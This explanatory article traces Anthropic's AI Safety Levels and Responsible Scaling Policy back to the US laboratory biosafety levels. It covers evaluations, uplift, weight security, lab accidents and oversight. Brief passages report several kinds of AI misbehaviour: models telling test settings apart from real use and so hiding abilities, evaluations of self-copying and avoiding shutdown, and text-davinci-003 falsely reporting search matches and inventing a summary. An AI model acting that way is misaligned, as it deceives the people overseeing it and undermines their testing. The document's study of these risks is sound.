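# AI Safety Levels and the biosafety levels they were modeled on

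## What an AI Safety Level is

An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a tier of precaution that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applies to AI models that might help cause a catastrophe. Higher levels require stricter protection. The levels are part of the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic introduced both in September 2023 and modeled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, four grades of precaution for laboratories that handle dangerous biological agents. Originally, ASL-1, the lowest level, covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic potential, such as a program that only plays chess, and ASL-3 covered systems that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

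The meaning of the term has since changed. In the first policy, effective September 19, 2023, an ASL was both a class of models and the safeguards that class required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), effective October 15 of that year, redefined it as only a set of safeguards. Every Claude model was still at ASL-2 when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025. Later that month, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective February 24, 2026, dropped the levels for future models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which followed in July, keeps the term for protections already in place on existing models.

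### Frontier models and catastrophic harm

Policies of this kind concern frontier models, which the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) defines as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development. This definition is relative, so a model built today that only equaled a 2023 frontier model would not count. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a fixed ability, so a cheap model can reach it years after the first expensive one did.

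Frontier models are also general-purpose, a term the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A model that can tutor a chemistry student may also be able to advise a poisoner, and developers and regulators have no separate "weapons model" to single out.

At launch, Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophic risks, meaning those in which a model directly causes large-scale devastation. This could happen because terrorists or a state misuse the model, for example to make a bioweapon, or because the model acts on its own against its designers' intent. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems as examples of catastrophe. The company uses the term in its plain meaning, separate from legal definitions such as the one in SB 53, a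 California law on frontier AI. The policy comes closest to specifying a scale in one threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which concerns events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A separate usage policy covers fraud, misinformation and hateful content, so a model's ASL does not indicate how often the model makes mistakes or helps someone commit fraud.

### Conditional commitments

The levels are based on conditional commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

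The tripwire in the primer's worked example is a model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Once a model has that ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release nor keep the model, which in practice probably means halting development once warning signs appear.

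Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can sign the same commitment, because the second group expects it to require little more than regular testing. The commitment also helps companies plan, since a company that expects its models to reach the tripwire in two years knows what its security team must have built by then.

The arrangement depends on how good the test for X is and on whether the developer is willing to stop when Y is not ready. In the original RSP, Anthropic explicitly committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, a research center on AI governance.

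Tests often fail to settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so a policy needs a rule for uncertain cases. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic also warned that, for a substantial period, it might be unable to show that models were either close to the threshold or clear of it. Other developers soon met the same problem. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 multiple companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

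### Evaluations and uplift

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, and developers use it to judge how close the model is to a threshold. For weapons, uplift is the quantity that matters. It is the help a model gives a person beyond what other sources would give. A model that only repeats a textbook provides no uplift, because the person could read the textbook instead.

The Carnegie Endowment describes the experiment that would measure uplift most directly. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise and instruct them to make and release a particular weapon, giving them moderate time and money, basic equipment, ordinary reference sources and the model. A control group would get the same task and resources without the model. Uplift would be the difference in success between the two groups.

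Nobody can run this experiment, so evaluators use substitutes. Participants can attempt laboratory tasks that mimic the hardest steps with a harmless proxy, such as a pathogen that does not spread among people. A human expert can play the part of a future model over chat, which shows researchers where advice helps most and gives them transcripts they can use to build automated tests. The cheapest substitute is to ask the model biology and chemistry questions and compare its answers with those of people working without a model.

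Most evaluations in 2024 were simple question-answering tests of this kind. Answering questions is easier than coaching a novice through months of laboratory work, so a model that does badly on these tests is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be near it. The tests were therefore most useful to developers while models were failing them. Once a model passes, its developer has to either run the slower studies or treat the model as dangerous without knowing whether it is.

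A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may still have that ability. It may do better with different prompts, extra tools or further training, so evaluators need skill and time to draw out its best performance. For the same reason, Anthropic required tests on versions of a model without the safety training that might hide an ability. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorized similar tasks. A newer problem, as Bengio and colleagues note, is that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Some developers leave a buffer by acting when results suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has reached it.

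Uplift also depends on the baseline it is measured against. In 2023 Anthropic named search engines and textbooks as the baseline. By 2026 a person denied one capable model could turn to another, so almost no single product would seem to add much compared with the alternatives. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic instead suggests a fixed baseline of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

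### Model weights and two kinds of safeguard

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief avoids the training cost and also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The Carnegie Endowment points out that anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, so that training offers little protection. The same goes for weights that a developer publishes on purpose.

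Developers therefore need two kinds of safeguard. Deployment safeguards protect against misuse by people who have access to the model, including the developer's own staff. Security safeguards protect the weights from theft, which would defeat both kinds of safeguard. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3, which remain on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), include examples of each. For deployment, the company planned to vet customers who needed looser limits, screen prompts and answers in real time with classifiers (AI models that sort text into harmful and harmless), monitor conversations more closely afterward, and respond rapidly to jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions but don't expose its weights. For security, it planned to require more than one person's approval for access to the weights, make that access temporary, and plant decoys, including fake weights, to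 catch intruders.

A threshold can require security and deployment safeguards at different levels. Under the 2025 policy, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic required ASL-3 security but not ASL-3 deployment safeguards. The company also had to make a written case that it had contained the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

In 2024 RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions. SL1 is meant to stop an amateur with several days and up to $1,000, and SL2 a capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. SL3 is meant to stop a crime syndicate with about ten experienced professionals, several months and $1 million, or an insider such as a disgruntled employee. SL4 is for the standard operations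 of leading state agencies, with roughly 100 specialists, a year and $10 million. SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. Systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but for SL5 systems RAND requires only a plausible claim that they can. RAND's level numbers don't correspond to Anthropic's. For example, SL3 covers insiders as senior as a leading researcher, whereas since May 2025 Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

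### Five questions to put to a tiered scheme

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025, and lawmakers have added their own tiers. The word "level" can mean quite different things in these schemes. Five questions show how they differ.

1. What carries the level? It may be a model, a set of safeguards, a building or a company. "ASL-3" describes a dangerous model if the level attaches to models, and a well-guarded one if it attaches to safeguards.
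2. Who draws the boundary between one level and the next? A developer that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them, and Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026.
3. How does anyone test on which side of the boundary a case falls? Some schemes rest on expert judgment after weeks of evaluation. Others use a figure that a company can calculate, such as how much computation went into training.
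4. What does the level oblige someone to do? The duty may be as light as publishing a report or as heavy as halting training.
5. Who enforces it? Under the 2025 policy Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether a model was safely below a threshold. A law can put a regulator or a court in that position.

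British film ratings are a simple example. Each rating applies to a film. The British Board of Film Classification defines the ratings, and its staff watch each film to decide which one it gets. An 18 rating requires cinemas to turn away anyone under 18, and the local councils that license the cinemas enforce the rule.

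## Laboratory biosafety levels, the scheme that was copied

Each US biosafety level (BSL) combines laboratory practices, safety equipment and building features. Laboratories have used the four levels, numbered BSL-1 to BSL-4, since 1984. The practice of grading precautions in four steps is older and grew out of two separate concerns, about laboratory staff catching the diseases they studied and about genetically altered organisms.

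### Origins, 1969 to 1984

Laboratory workers have caught infections from their samples throughout the history of microbiology. The first edition of the US biosafety manual, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989), begins with surveys of these infections. In 1949 Sulkin and Pike described 222 viral infections, 21 of them fatal. In 1951 they reported that a questionnaire sent to 5,000 laboratories had brought the count to 1,342 cases, only a third of which had been published. By 1976 the total was 3,921.

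Known accidents accounted for fewer than a fifth of these infections. In most of the others, the only known fact was that the person had worked with the agent. The most likely explanation, though nobody could confirm it, was aerosols, particles fine enough to float in the air and reach the lungs. Ordinary laboratory jobs such as pipetting and centrifuging produce them, usually without anyone noticing. Being careful does little against such a hazard, and the higher biosafety levels rely heavily on enclosures and ventilation.

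In 1969 the US Public Health Service issued a booklet, *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, that sorted disease-causing organisms into classes by how dangerous they were. Laboratories used it as a general reference for the next 15 years.

The second worry concerned recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how the work could resume. Their summary statement recommended matching containment as closely as possible to the estimated risk of each experiment, and it described four grades of risk: minimal, low, moderate and high.

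The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976. The NIH Guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, from an ordinary laboratory with good technique to a sealed facility with airlocks. A separate scale covered biological containment, in which researchers use weakened host organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

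By then the United States had one scale for organisms and another for experiments, but no detailed manual for handling particular pathogens. NIH and the federal public health agency now called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published one, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), in March 1984. It took its four-part format from the 1969 booklet, and its levels parallel P1 to P4. It is now in its sixth edition, dated 2020.

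### The four levels

The table follows *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), in which ABSA International, the association of biosafety professionals, goes through the manual's sixth edition. The example organisms come from the 1984 edition.

| Level | Agents | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults (*Bacillus subtilis*) | Hand-washing, no food or drink, care with sharps, decontamination of surfaces and waste | Gloves and laboratory coats | Ordinary room with a sink |
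| BSL-2 | Agents that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk (hepatitis B virus, salmonellae) | Limited access, occupational health program | Biosafety cabinet for any procedure that may splash or make an aerosol | Much the same as BSL-1, with an autoclave (a steam sterilizer) available |
| BSL-3 | Agents that may cause serious or lethal disease through inhalation (*Mycobacterium tuberculosis*) | Controlled access, two layers of container for live material that leaves the room | Biosafety cabinet for all open live material, solid-front gowns, respirators as needed | Two self-closing doors in a row, inward airflow, hands-free sink, yearly performance tests |
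| BSL-4 | Dangerous and exotic agents, often fatal, with no vaccine or treatment (Lassa virus) | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, daily checks of life-support systems | Full-body suits with their own air supply | Airlocks, sealed walls, floor and ceiling, separate ventilation that never recirculates air |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. BSL-1 roughly matches what school and university teaching laboratories already do. At BSL-2, infection usually comes from a needle stick, a splash in the eye or a contaminated hand touching the mouth. Staff can still do much of the work on an open bench, but they use a biosafety cabinet for anything likely to splash or make an aerosol. The cabinet is a ventilated enclosure whose airflow carries particles away from the worker and through a filter. The 1984 manual describes a single type of building, the "basic laboratory",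 for both levels, so the two differ mostly in behavior and equipment.

At BSL-3, inhaling infectious agents becomes the main danger, and containment starts to depend on the building's design. The ventilation system draws air from the corridor into the laboratory so that contaminated air does not drift out when someone opens a door. A university would need to do building work to bring an old room without this ventilation up to BSL-3.

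At BSL-4 the designers assume that a single exposure may kill. Workers' suits hold air at a higher pressure than the room, so a tear blows air outward. The laboratory decontaminates all waste before it leaves. The level also covers relatives of known BSL-4 agents whose risk of transmission is still unknown, so a laboratory with an unfamiliar virus of this kind starts at this highest level and moves to a lower one only after learning more.

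The 1984 manual calls strict adherence to standard technique the most important element of containment, so a BSL-3 room with untrained staff doesn't provide BSL-3 protection.

### Why a risk group is not a biosafety level

A risk group is a class of organisms. NIH's current list still has nearly the same title as the 1969 booklet. Risk Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease that may have a treatment, and Risk Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease that usually has none.

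Biosafety levels "correlate with but do not equate to" risk groups, according to St. Olaf College's laboratory safety page *Risk Groups*. Both scales run from 1 to 4, and a Risk Group 3 virus often, but not always, belongs in a BSL-3 laboratory. The fifth edition of CDC and NIH's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2007) bases the levels on four main criteria: how infectious the agent is, how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads, and the nature of the work. A risk group can reflect the first three but not the fourth, because the organism is the same whatever people do with it. The trade magazine Lab Manager accordingly describes a biosafety level as the conclusion of a risk assessment, which may differ for the same organism depending on the task, the volume and the concentration.

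The biosafety level required for the virus that caused the 2003 SARS epidemic depended on the work being done. CDC's guidance from that period, *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens Associated with SARS-CoV*, called for BSL-2 practices in a biosafety cabinet for diagnostic tests on patients' stool and respiratory specimens. It required a BSL-3 facility and BSL-3 practices for growing the virus in cell culture. Culturing multiplies the virus, so a spill or a faulty centrifuge can release far more of it than an accident with a small diagnostic specimen, which may contain none.

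HIV has a similar split, although NIH puts it in Risk Group 3. The University of Maryland's *HIV FactSheet* (2021) recommends BSL-2 for blood-contaminated clinical specimens, body fluids and tissues, and treats producing research quantities of the virus as a separate activity.

The 1984 manual used Lassa virus as its example of a BSL-4 agent and classed all handling of potentially infectious diagnostic material from such diseases as high-risk. But hospitals have to test patients who may have Lassa fever or Ebola, because these patients may turn out to have malaria. CDC's *Guidance on Performing Routine Diagnostic Testing for Patients with Suspected VHFs* (viral hemorrhagic fevers) now advises that ordinary clinical laboratories can safely run blood counts, liver tests and malaria smears on these patients. Staff wear gloves, a fluid-resistant gown, a surgical mask and eye protection, and use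 a biosafety cabinet whenever possible. CDC considers the risk of transmission in a clinical laboratory similar to that from HIV or hepatitis B.

The recommended level for the same task can change over time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CDC guidance recommended BSL-3 for growing SARS-CoV-2. The agency revised its advice in December 2024, and its *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) recommends BSL-2 as the minimum for both growing the virus and diagnostic work. Laboratories still have to assess their own risks, and CDC warns them not to apply the lower minimum to other coronaviruses.

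### The World Health Organization drops the numbers

Earlier editions of the World Health Organization (WHO) biosafety manual used risk groups and numbered levels. WHO dropped that structure in its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020). WHO explains that the old classification was a logical place to start but led to the misconception that an agent's risk group directly corresponds to the biosafety level of a laboratory. The actual risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people who carry it out.

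The new manual begins by distinguishing hazards from risks. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a virus in a tube. Its risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A laboratory therefore gathers information about the agent and the planned work, evaluates the risks, develops a strategy for controlling them, selects and applies control measures, and then reviews the result.

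Every laboratory must meet core requirements, including good technique, trained staff, protective equipment and a plan for emergencies. If these do not reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the laboratory adds heightened control measures suited to the problem. Maximum containment measures are for the most dangerous work. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* notes that WHO also supplies risk assessment templates and four completed examples.

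Cost was part of the reason for the change. A poor country that believes every dangerous virus needs an expensive high-containment building may end up with no testing. WHO wants laboratories to spend money where it reduces risk, so that more countries have access to clinical tests and research. It cites COVID-19 as an example. People ran rapid tests outside laboratories, while others isolated the virus under heightened control measures.

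The change is limited, since WHO still has three grades of precaution and American practice has moved in the same direction while keeping its numbered levels. ABSA International describes a six-step risk assessment in the sixth edition of BMBL, and CDC and NIH name risk assessment as the manual's core principle in the foreword. A numbered level is still easier to communicate, and an inspector can check a room against a list of features. Under WHO's approach, the inspector also has to judge whether the laboratory's reasoning was sound.

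### Advice, funding conditions and law

BMBL has no legal force of its own. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes the manual as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document", though it acknowledges that some people use it as one. The laboratory's director and safety staff decide how to apply it. In the foreword to the fifth edition, CDC and NIH acknowledged that laws and regulations had made compliance mandatory in some circumstances.

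The NIH Guidelines are stronger because an institution that breaks them can lose its funding. NIH (2026) describes them as a term and condition of its awards to institutions that conduct research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids. Each institution must register an Institutional Biosafety Committee, a local panel that reviews experiments, and must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within 30 days. It must notify NIH immediately of an overt exposure at BSL-2, or of even a potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4. An institution that takes no NIH money has little to lose by breaking the Guidelines, and they do not cover laboratories that study only natural, unmodified pathogens.

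Federal law governs select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the government has listed as severe threats to public health or agriculture. Anthrax is one of them, and the manual's *Agent Summary Statements* note that a laboratory must register with CDC or the Department of Agriculture to possess, use, store or transfer it. Federal regulations also require a written biosafety plan. *Select Agents and Toxins Biosafety/Biocontainment Plan Guidance* (2017), from CDC and the Department of Agriculture's inspection service, APHIS, gives instructions for the plan. Federal inspectors visit registered laboratories, and a person who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registration can go to prison.

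The federal Bloodborne Pathogens Standard, a workplace rule, also requires employers whose workers handle human specimens to have a written plan for controlling exposure. A private company that works on an unlisted pathogen without NIH funding may face no other federal biosafety rule, though state or local rules may apply. Whether BSL-3 precautions are compulsory therefore depends on the organism, the kind of research and who funds it.

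### When containment failed

According to the 1984 manual, laboratory work posed little danger to the public. CDC had recorded 109 laboratory infections between 1947 and 1973, with no secondary cases among family members or other contacts. The manual lists only a few exceptions. Two laboratory outbreaks of smallpox in England, in 1973 and 1978, led to three secondary cases. Six employees of a commercial laundry caught Q fever, a bacterial disease, after handling a laboratory's linens and uniforms.

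In spring 2004, months after the global SARS epidemic had ended, two researchers at China's National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught the disease. WHO counted nine cases in all, including a nurse who had cared for one of the researchers and that researcher's mother, who died. Chinese investigators traced the outbreak to virus that staff had treated to make it harmless and then used in an ordinary laboratory. The treatment had not killed all of the virus, and nobody had properly checked whether it had worked.

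Ten years later CDC made a similar mistake with anthrax. On June 5, 2014, a scientist in a BSL-3 laboratory at its Atlanta headquarters treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical so that colleagues could test a faster way to identify them. The scientist put part of the material on culture plates to check for growth. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, so staff moved the samples to BSL-2 laboratories, where people handled them without the precautions that live anthrax requires. On June 13 a colleague found growth on a plate left in the BSL-3 laboratory. CDC announced that about 75 employees might have been exposed and offered them antibiotics. None fell ill, and the agency's review concluded that contact with live bacteria was extremely unlikely but not impossible.

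In both cases dangerous material left high containment because people believed it was dead. The precautions in the receiving laboratories would have been adequate for dead material. A biosafety level protects people only if they know what is in the tube. Here that knowledge depended on a sterility test, which was missing in one case and too short in the other. The sixth edition of BMBL has a new appendix on inactivation and how to verify it, and ABSA International also lists added detail on transferring BSL-3 samples to lower containment.

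These cases cannot show how well the levels work overall. To calculate an infection rate, researchers need to know how many people worked with an agent as well as how many fell ill, and the 1984 manual said that such rates were typically unavailable. The reports that NIH now collects leave out research outside its Guidelines, so they do not supply the missing rates for US laboratories as a whole.

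### US oversight in 2025 and 2026

The federal government is changing both its rules on which experiments it will fund and its rules on how laboratories must conduct experiments.

The first change concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for dangerous work of this kind and called for a new policy. The *U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* followed in July 2026. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called it the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research (quoted in Salgado, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*, 2026). The policy also increases review and reporting for other life-science projects. Scientists' reactions were mixed. Even some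 supporters of tighter regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would make it harder to know which studies the government will support, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Biosafety levels do not settle that question, because they only specify how to do an experiment safely once someone has decided to do it.

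The second change would replace the NIH Guidelines. NIH announced the effort in September 2025, held six regional listening sessions, and published a draft on August 19, 2026. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover biomedical laboratory research with all biohazards that may threaten human health, including natural pathogens and toxins. It would still be a condition of funding, but an institution that receives any NIH money would have to apply it to all its covered research, whoever paid for it. NIH also asked the public how it might encourage laboratories not covered by the policy to comply voluntarily.

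Oversight would have three tiers, with the federal government, the institution or the individual investigator responsible depending on the risk. Institutions would need NIH to approve a written assurance of compliance, valid for four years. They would have to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including potential exposures, and every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection at any level.

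NIH also asked whether risk groups are still a useful baseline for assessing risk, compared with the biosafety levels in BMBL. It singled out genetically modified agents, which may no longer behave like the organism their initial risk group was based on. The comment period ran until October 19, 2026. The draft would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, and the current Guidelines apply until then.

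## Anthropic's 2023 policy, which sorted models into levels

People had compared AI with dangerous biology for years before Anthropic published its policy. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), for example, likens the risks of AI to those of recombinant DNA and describes how the Asilomar conference responded to them. That comparison did not involve levels. AI Safety Levels combine two proposals that others had already published separately. One was to borrow the biosafety levels, and the other was to choose a model's precautions based on tests of its dangerous abilities.

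### Earlier proposals

The suggestion that machine learning borrow biosafety's levels had been published by 2019. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) considered how researchers should release machine-learning work that could help people fake voices, faces, video and text. They looked at how other fields handle hazardous research and identified practices machine learning might copy, including biosafety's "safety level designations" and the bodies, such as the CDC, that define them.

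The levels Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested would have governed access to research. People or organizations could apply for vetting and, once approved, see all material at a given safety level. Ovadya and Whittlestone offered this as one option among many, and they did not define any levels or say what a developer should do before training a model.

The proposal to tie precautions to tests owes much to ARC Evals, then a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later the independent organization METR. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk about the team's work, Barnes (2023) argued for conditional commitments that all developers would share. Developers often take risks because they expect rivals to take them anyway, and they would have less reason to if those rivals had agreed to the same standard.

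Barnes's team tested whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then one of the company's most capable public models, was far from that threshold. When its search of a file found nothing, the model wrote that it had found matches and made up a summary of them.

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* set out a broader plan for building such tests into AI governance. An undated forum post from about the same period, *Safety standards*, gives an example of a conditional rule, under which a lab whose system could replicate autonomously would have to spend at least 5% of the system's training costs on security audits over one month before deploying it.

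Another forum post, *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, applied the laboratory levels to AI regulation on June 29, 2023, less than three months before Anthropic's policy. It recommended the CDC and NIH manual as inspiration for AI rules, with looser or stricter standards depending on a model's risk. The writer, who disclaimed any expertise in biosafety, suggested that a microbe's infectivity and transmissibility might correspond to an AI model's ability to copy itself and how fast it does so.

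A month later, *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity* (Hadshar, 2023) reported on about 40 hours of research done for Holden Karnofsky, who had asked for case studies of standards. ARC Evals later thanked Karnofsky for help with framing responsible scaling policies, so at least one person close to that work had commissioned research on laboratory rules that summer.

### Who devised the levels

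ARC Evals published its own account of these policies on September 26, 2023, a week after Anthropic's took effect. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a good policy covers five things:

- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to continue
- the protections needed to contain catastrophic risks
- evaluation procedures that catch early warning signs
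- the response if a model passes the limits before protections are ready, including a pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its word

ARC Evals credited Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, with much of the intellectual content, and Anthropic credited him and ARC Evals with the general framework. ARC Evals' account has no numbered levels or comparison with biosafety, so the levels appear to be Anthropic's addition.

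In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive recalls spending 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, writing multiple drafts from scratch and "devising and proposing the ASL system". He does not explain how he came to model the levels on biosafety.

It is not known who first drew the comparison or whether anyone at Anthropic had read the 2019 paper or the June 2023 post. *Safety standards* described the discussion of such ideas as largely non-public, so someone may have first suggested the comparison in an unrecorded conversation. Several people may also have thought of it independently, since biosafety levels are a familiar example of graded precautions.

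### The levels in version 1.0

In the policy, Anthropic describes the levels as "modeled loosely after" the US biosafety standards. It notes that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs would cover models that nobody had built. Anthropic therefore defined only the levels it expected to need soon. It promised to define ASL-4, and tests for it, before training any ASL-3 model, and to define ASL-5 before training any ASL-4 model.

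Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm that would not have occurred without the model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each level, it considered containment measures to prevent the model's theft or escape and deployment measures to prevent harm from its use.

| Level | Dangerous abilities | Measures for holding the model | Measures for using or releasing it |
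|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously none that could cause a catastrophe | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs, but no significant increase in risk | Security against opportunistic attackers, tests for signs of ASL-3 | Current good practice, such as a usage policy and training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security against non-state attackers, tests for signs of ASL-4 | Expert attempts at misuse that fail, automated detection, controls on staff use |
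| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model at this level might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would also find, or rarer information too unreliable to be useful.

A model could reach ASL-3 through either misuse or autonomy. It met the misuse criterion if access to it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. This baseline excluded other companies' language models, because otherwise each developer could have excused a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. A model's level could fall if society's defenses improved or the dangerous information became widely available in other ways.

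Anthropic listed five sample tasks for testing autonomy, each meant to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and spread it across an almost undefended test network. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected developers could easily improve a 10% success rate. It reached the warning threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to change them.

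A model also counted as ASL-3 if further work could give it either ability for less than 1% of its training cost. Removing safety training would almost certainly cost less than that, so safety training generally did not lower a model's level.

Anthropic offered only guesses about what would put a model at ASL-4. AI might have become the main source of risk in a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The model might be able to survive and multiply in the real world indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it, or its weights might massively boost a malicious AI program. Anthropic expected to need an "affirmative case" that such a model would not try to undermine its safeguards, but nobody then knew how to make one. The company also expected levels beyond ASL-4, whereas the biosafety scale stops at four.

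### Precautions at ASL-2 and ASL-3

Anthropic already followed most of the ASL-2 measures or had promised them to the White House in July 2023. It would limit access to the model weights to staff who needed it for their jobs, and watch for insider threats. It would also publish a description of each significant new model it released, give users a way to report dangerous outputs, and screen prompts and answers with a classifier.

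The requirements for ASL-3 were much stricter. Anthropic had to have the containment measures in place before training an ASL-3 model. These measures had to make groups without state backing unlikely to succeed in stealing the model's weights, and prevent states from stealing them without significant expense. Anthropic would also share its training techniques only with those who needed to know them, because someone who learned them could build a similar model without stealing the weights.

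The deployment measures applied before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model. The most demanding was red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results out of a model. World-class experts would spend at least many dozens of hours on each topic, and Anthropic could deploy the model only if the experts failed to get information that significantly helped with a catastrophe. Many companies promised to carry out red-teaming, but Anthropic promised a particular result, which Amodei acknowledged in his prepared remarks would require research breakthroughs.

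The red-teaming had to cover every form in which Anthropic offered the model. Anthropic recognized that a model whose weights it published might never pass. Anthropic would keep records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days and fix newly discovered weaknesses promptly, for example within half the time a catastrophe would realistically take. It could still give a small group of vetted users access to potentially dangerous abilities for legitimate work such as cancer research.

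### When Anthropic had to test

A developer that tests a model only after training may discover that it already has a dangerous model. Anthropic therefore committed to test during training as well, after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computation that would have been needed to produce the same model without improvements in training methods. If better methods let 100 units of computation do what once took 200, the effective compute is 200.

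Anthropic also had to test every three months, because a model can gain abilities from new tools or further training without a large increase in compute. The three-month limit could easily apply before a fourfold increase in compute did. Amodei put the growth in available computation at eightfold a year, and at that pace a fourfold increase takes eight months.

The tests were supposed to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning a test should detect warning signs at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger begins. The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests because a model can cross the warning line just after a test and go unnoticed until the next one.

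Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the test gives a warning from 100 units upward. In the worst case, Anthropic tests at 99 units, finds nothing and tests again at four times that amount, 396. The second test gives a warning while the model is still well below 600. The table repeats the calculation with smaller buffers.

| Safety buffer | Warning line | Last test without a warning | Next test | Room left before 600 |
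|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 200 | 199 | 796 | None, since the model passed 600 before the test |
| Fourfold | 150 | 149 | 596 | 4 units |
| Sixfold | 100 | 99 | 396 | 204 units |

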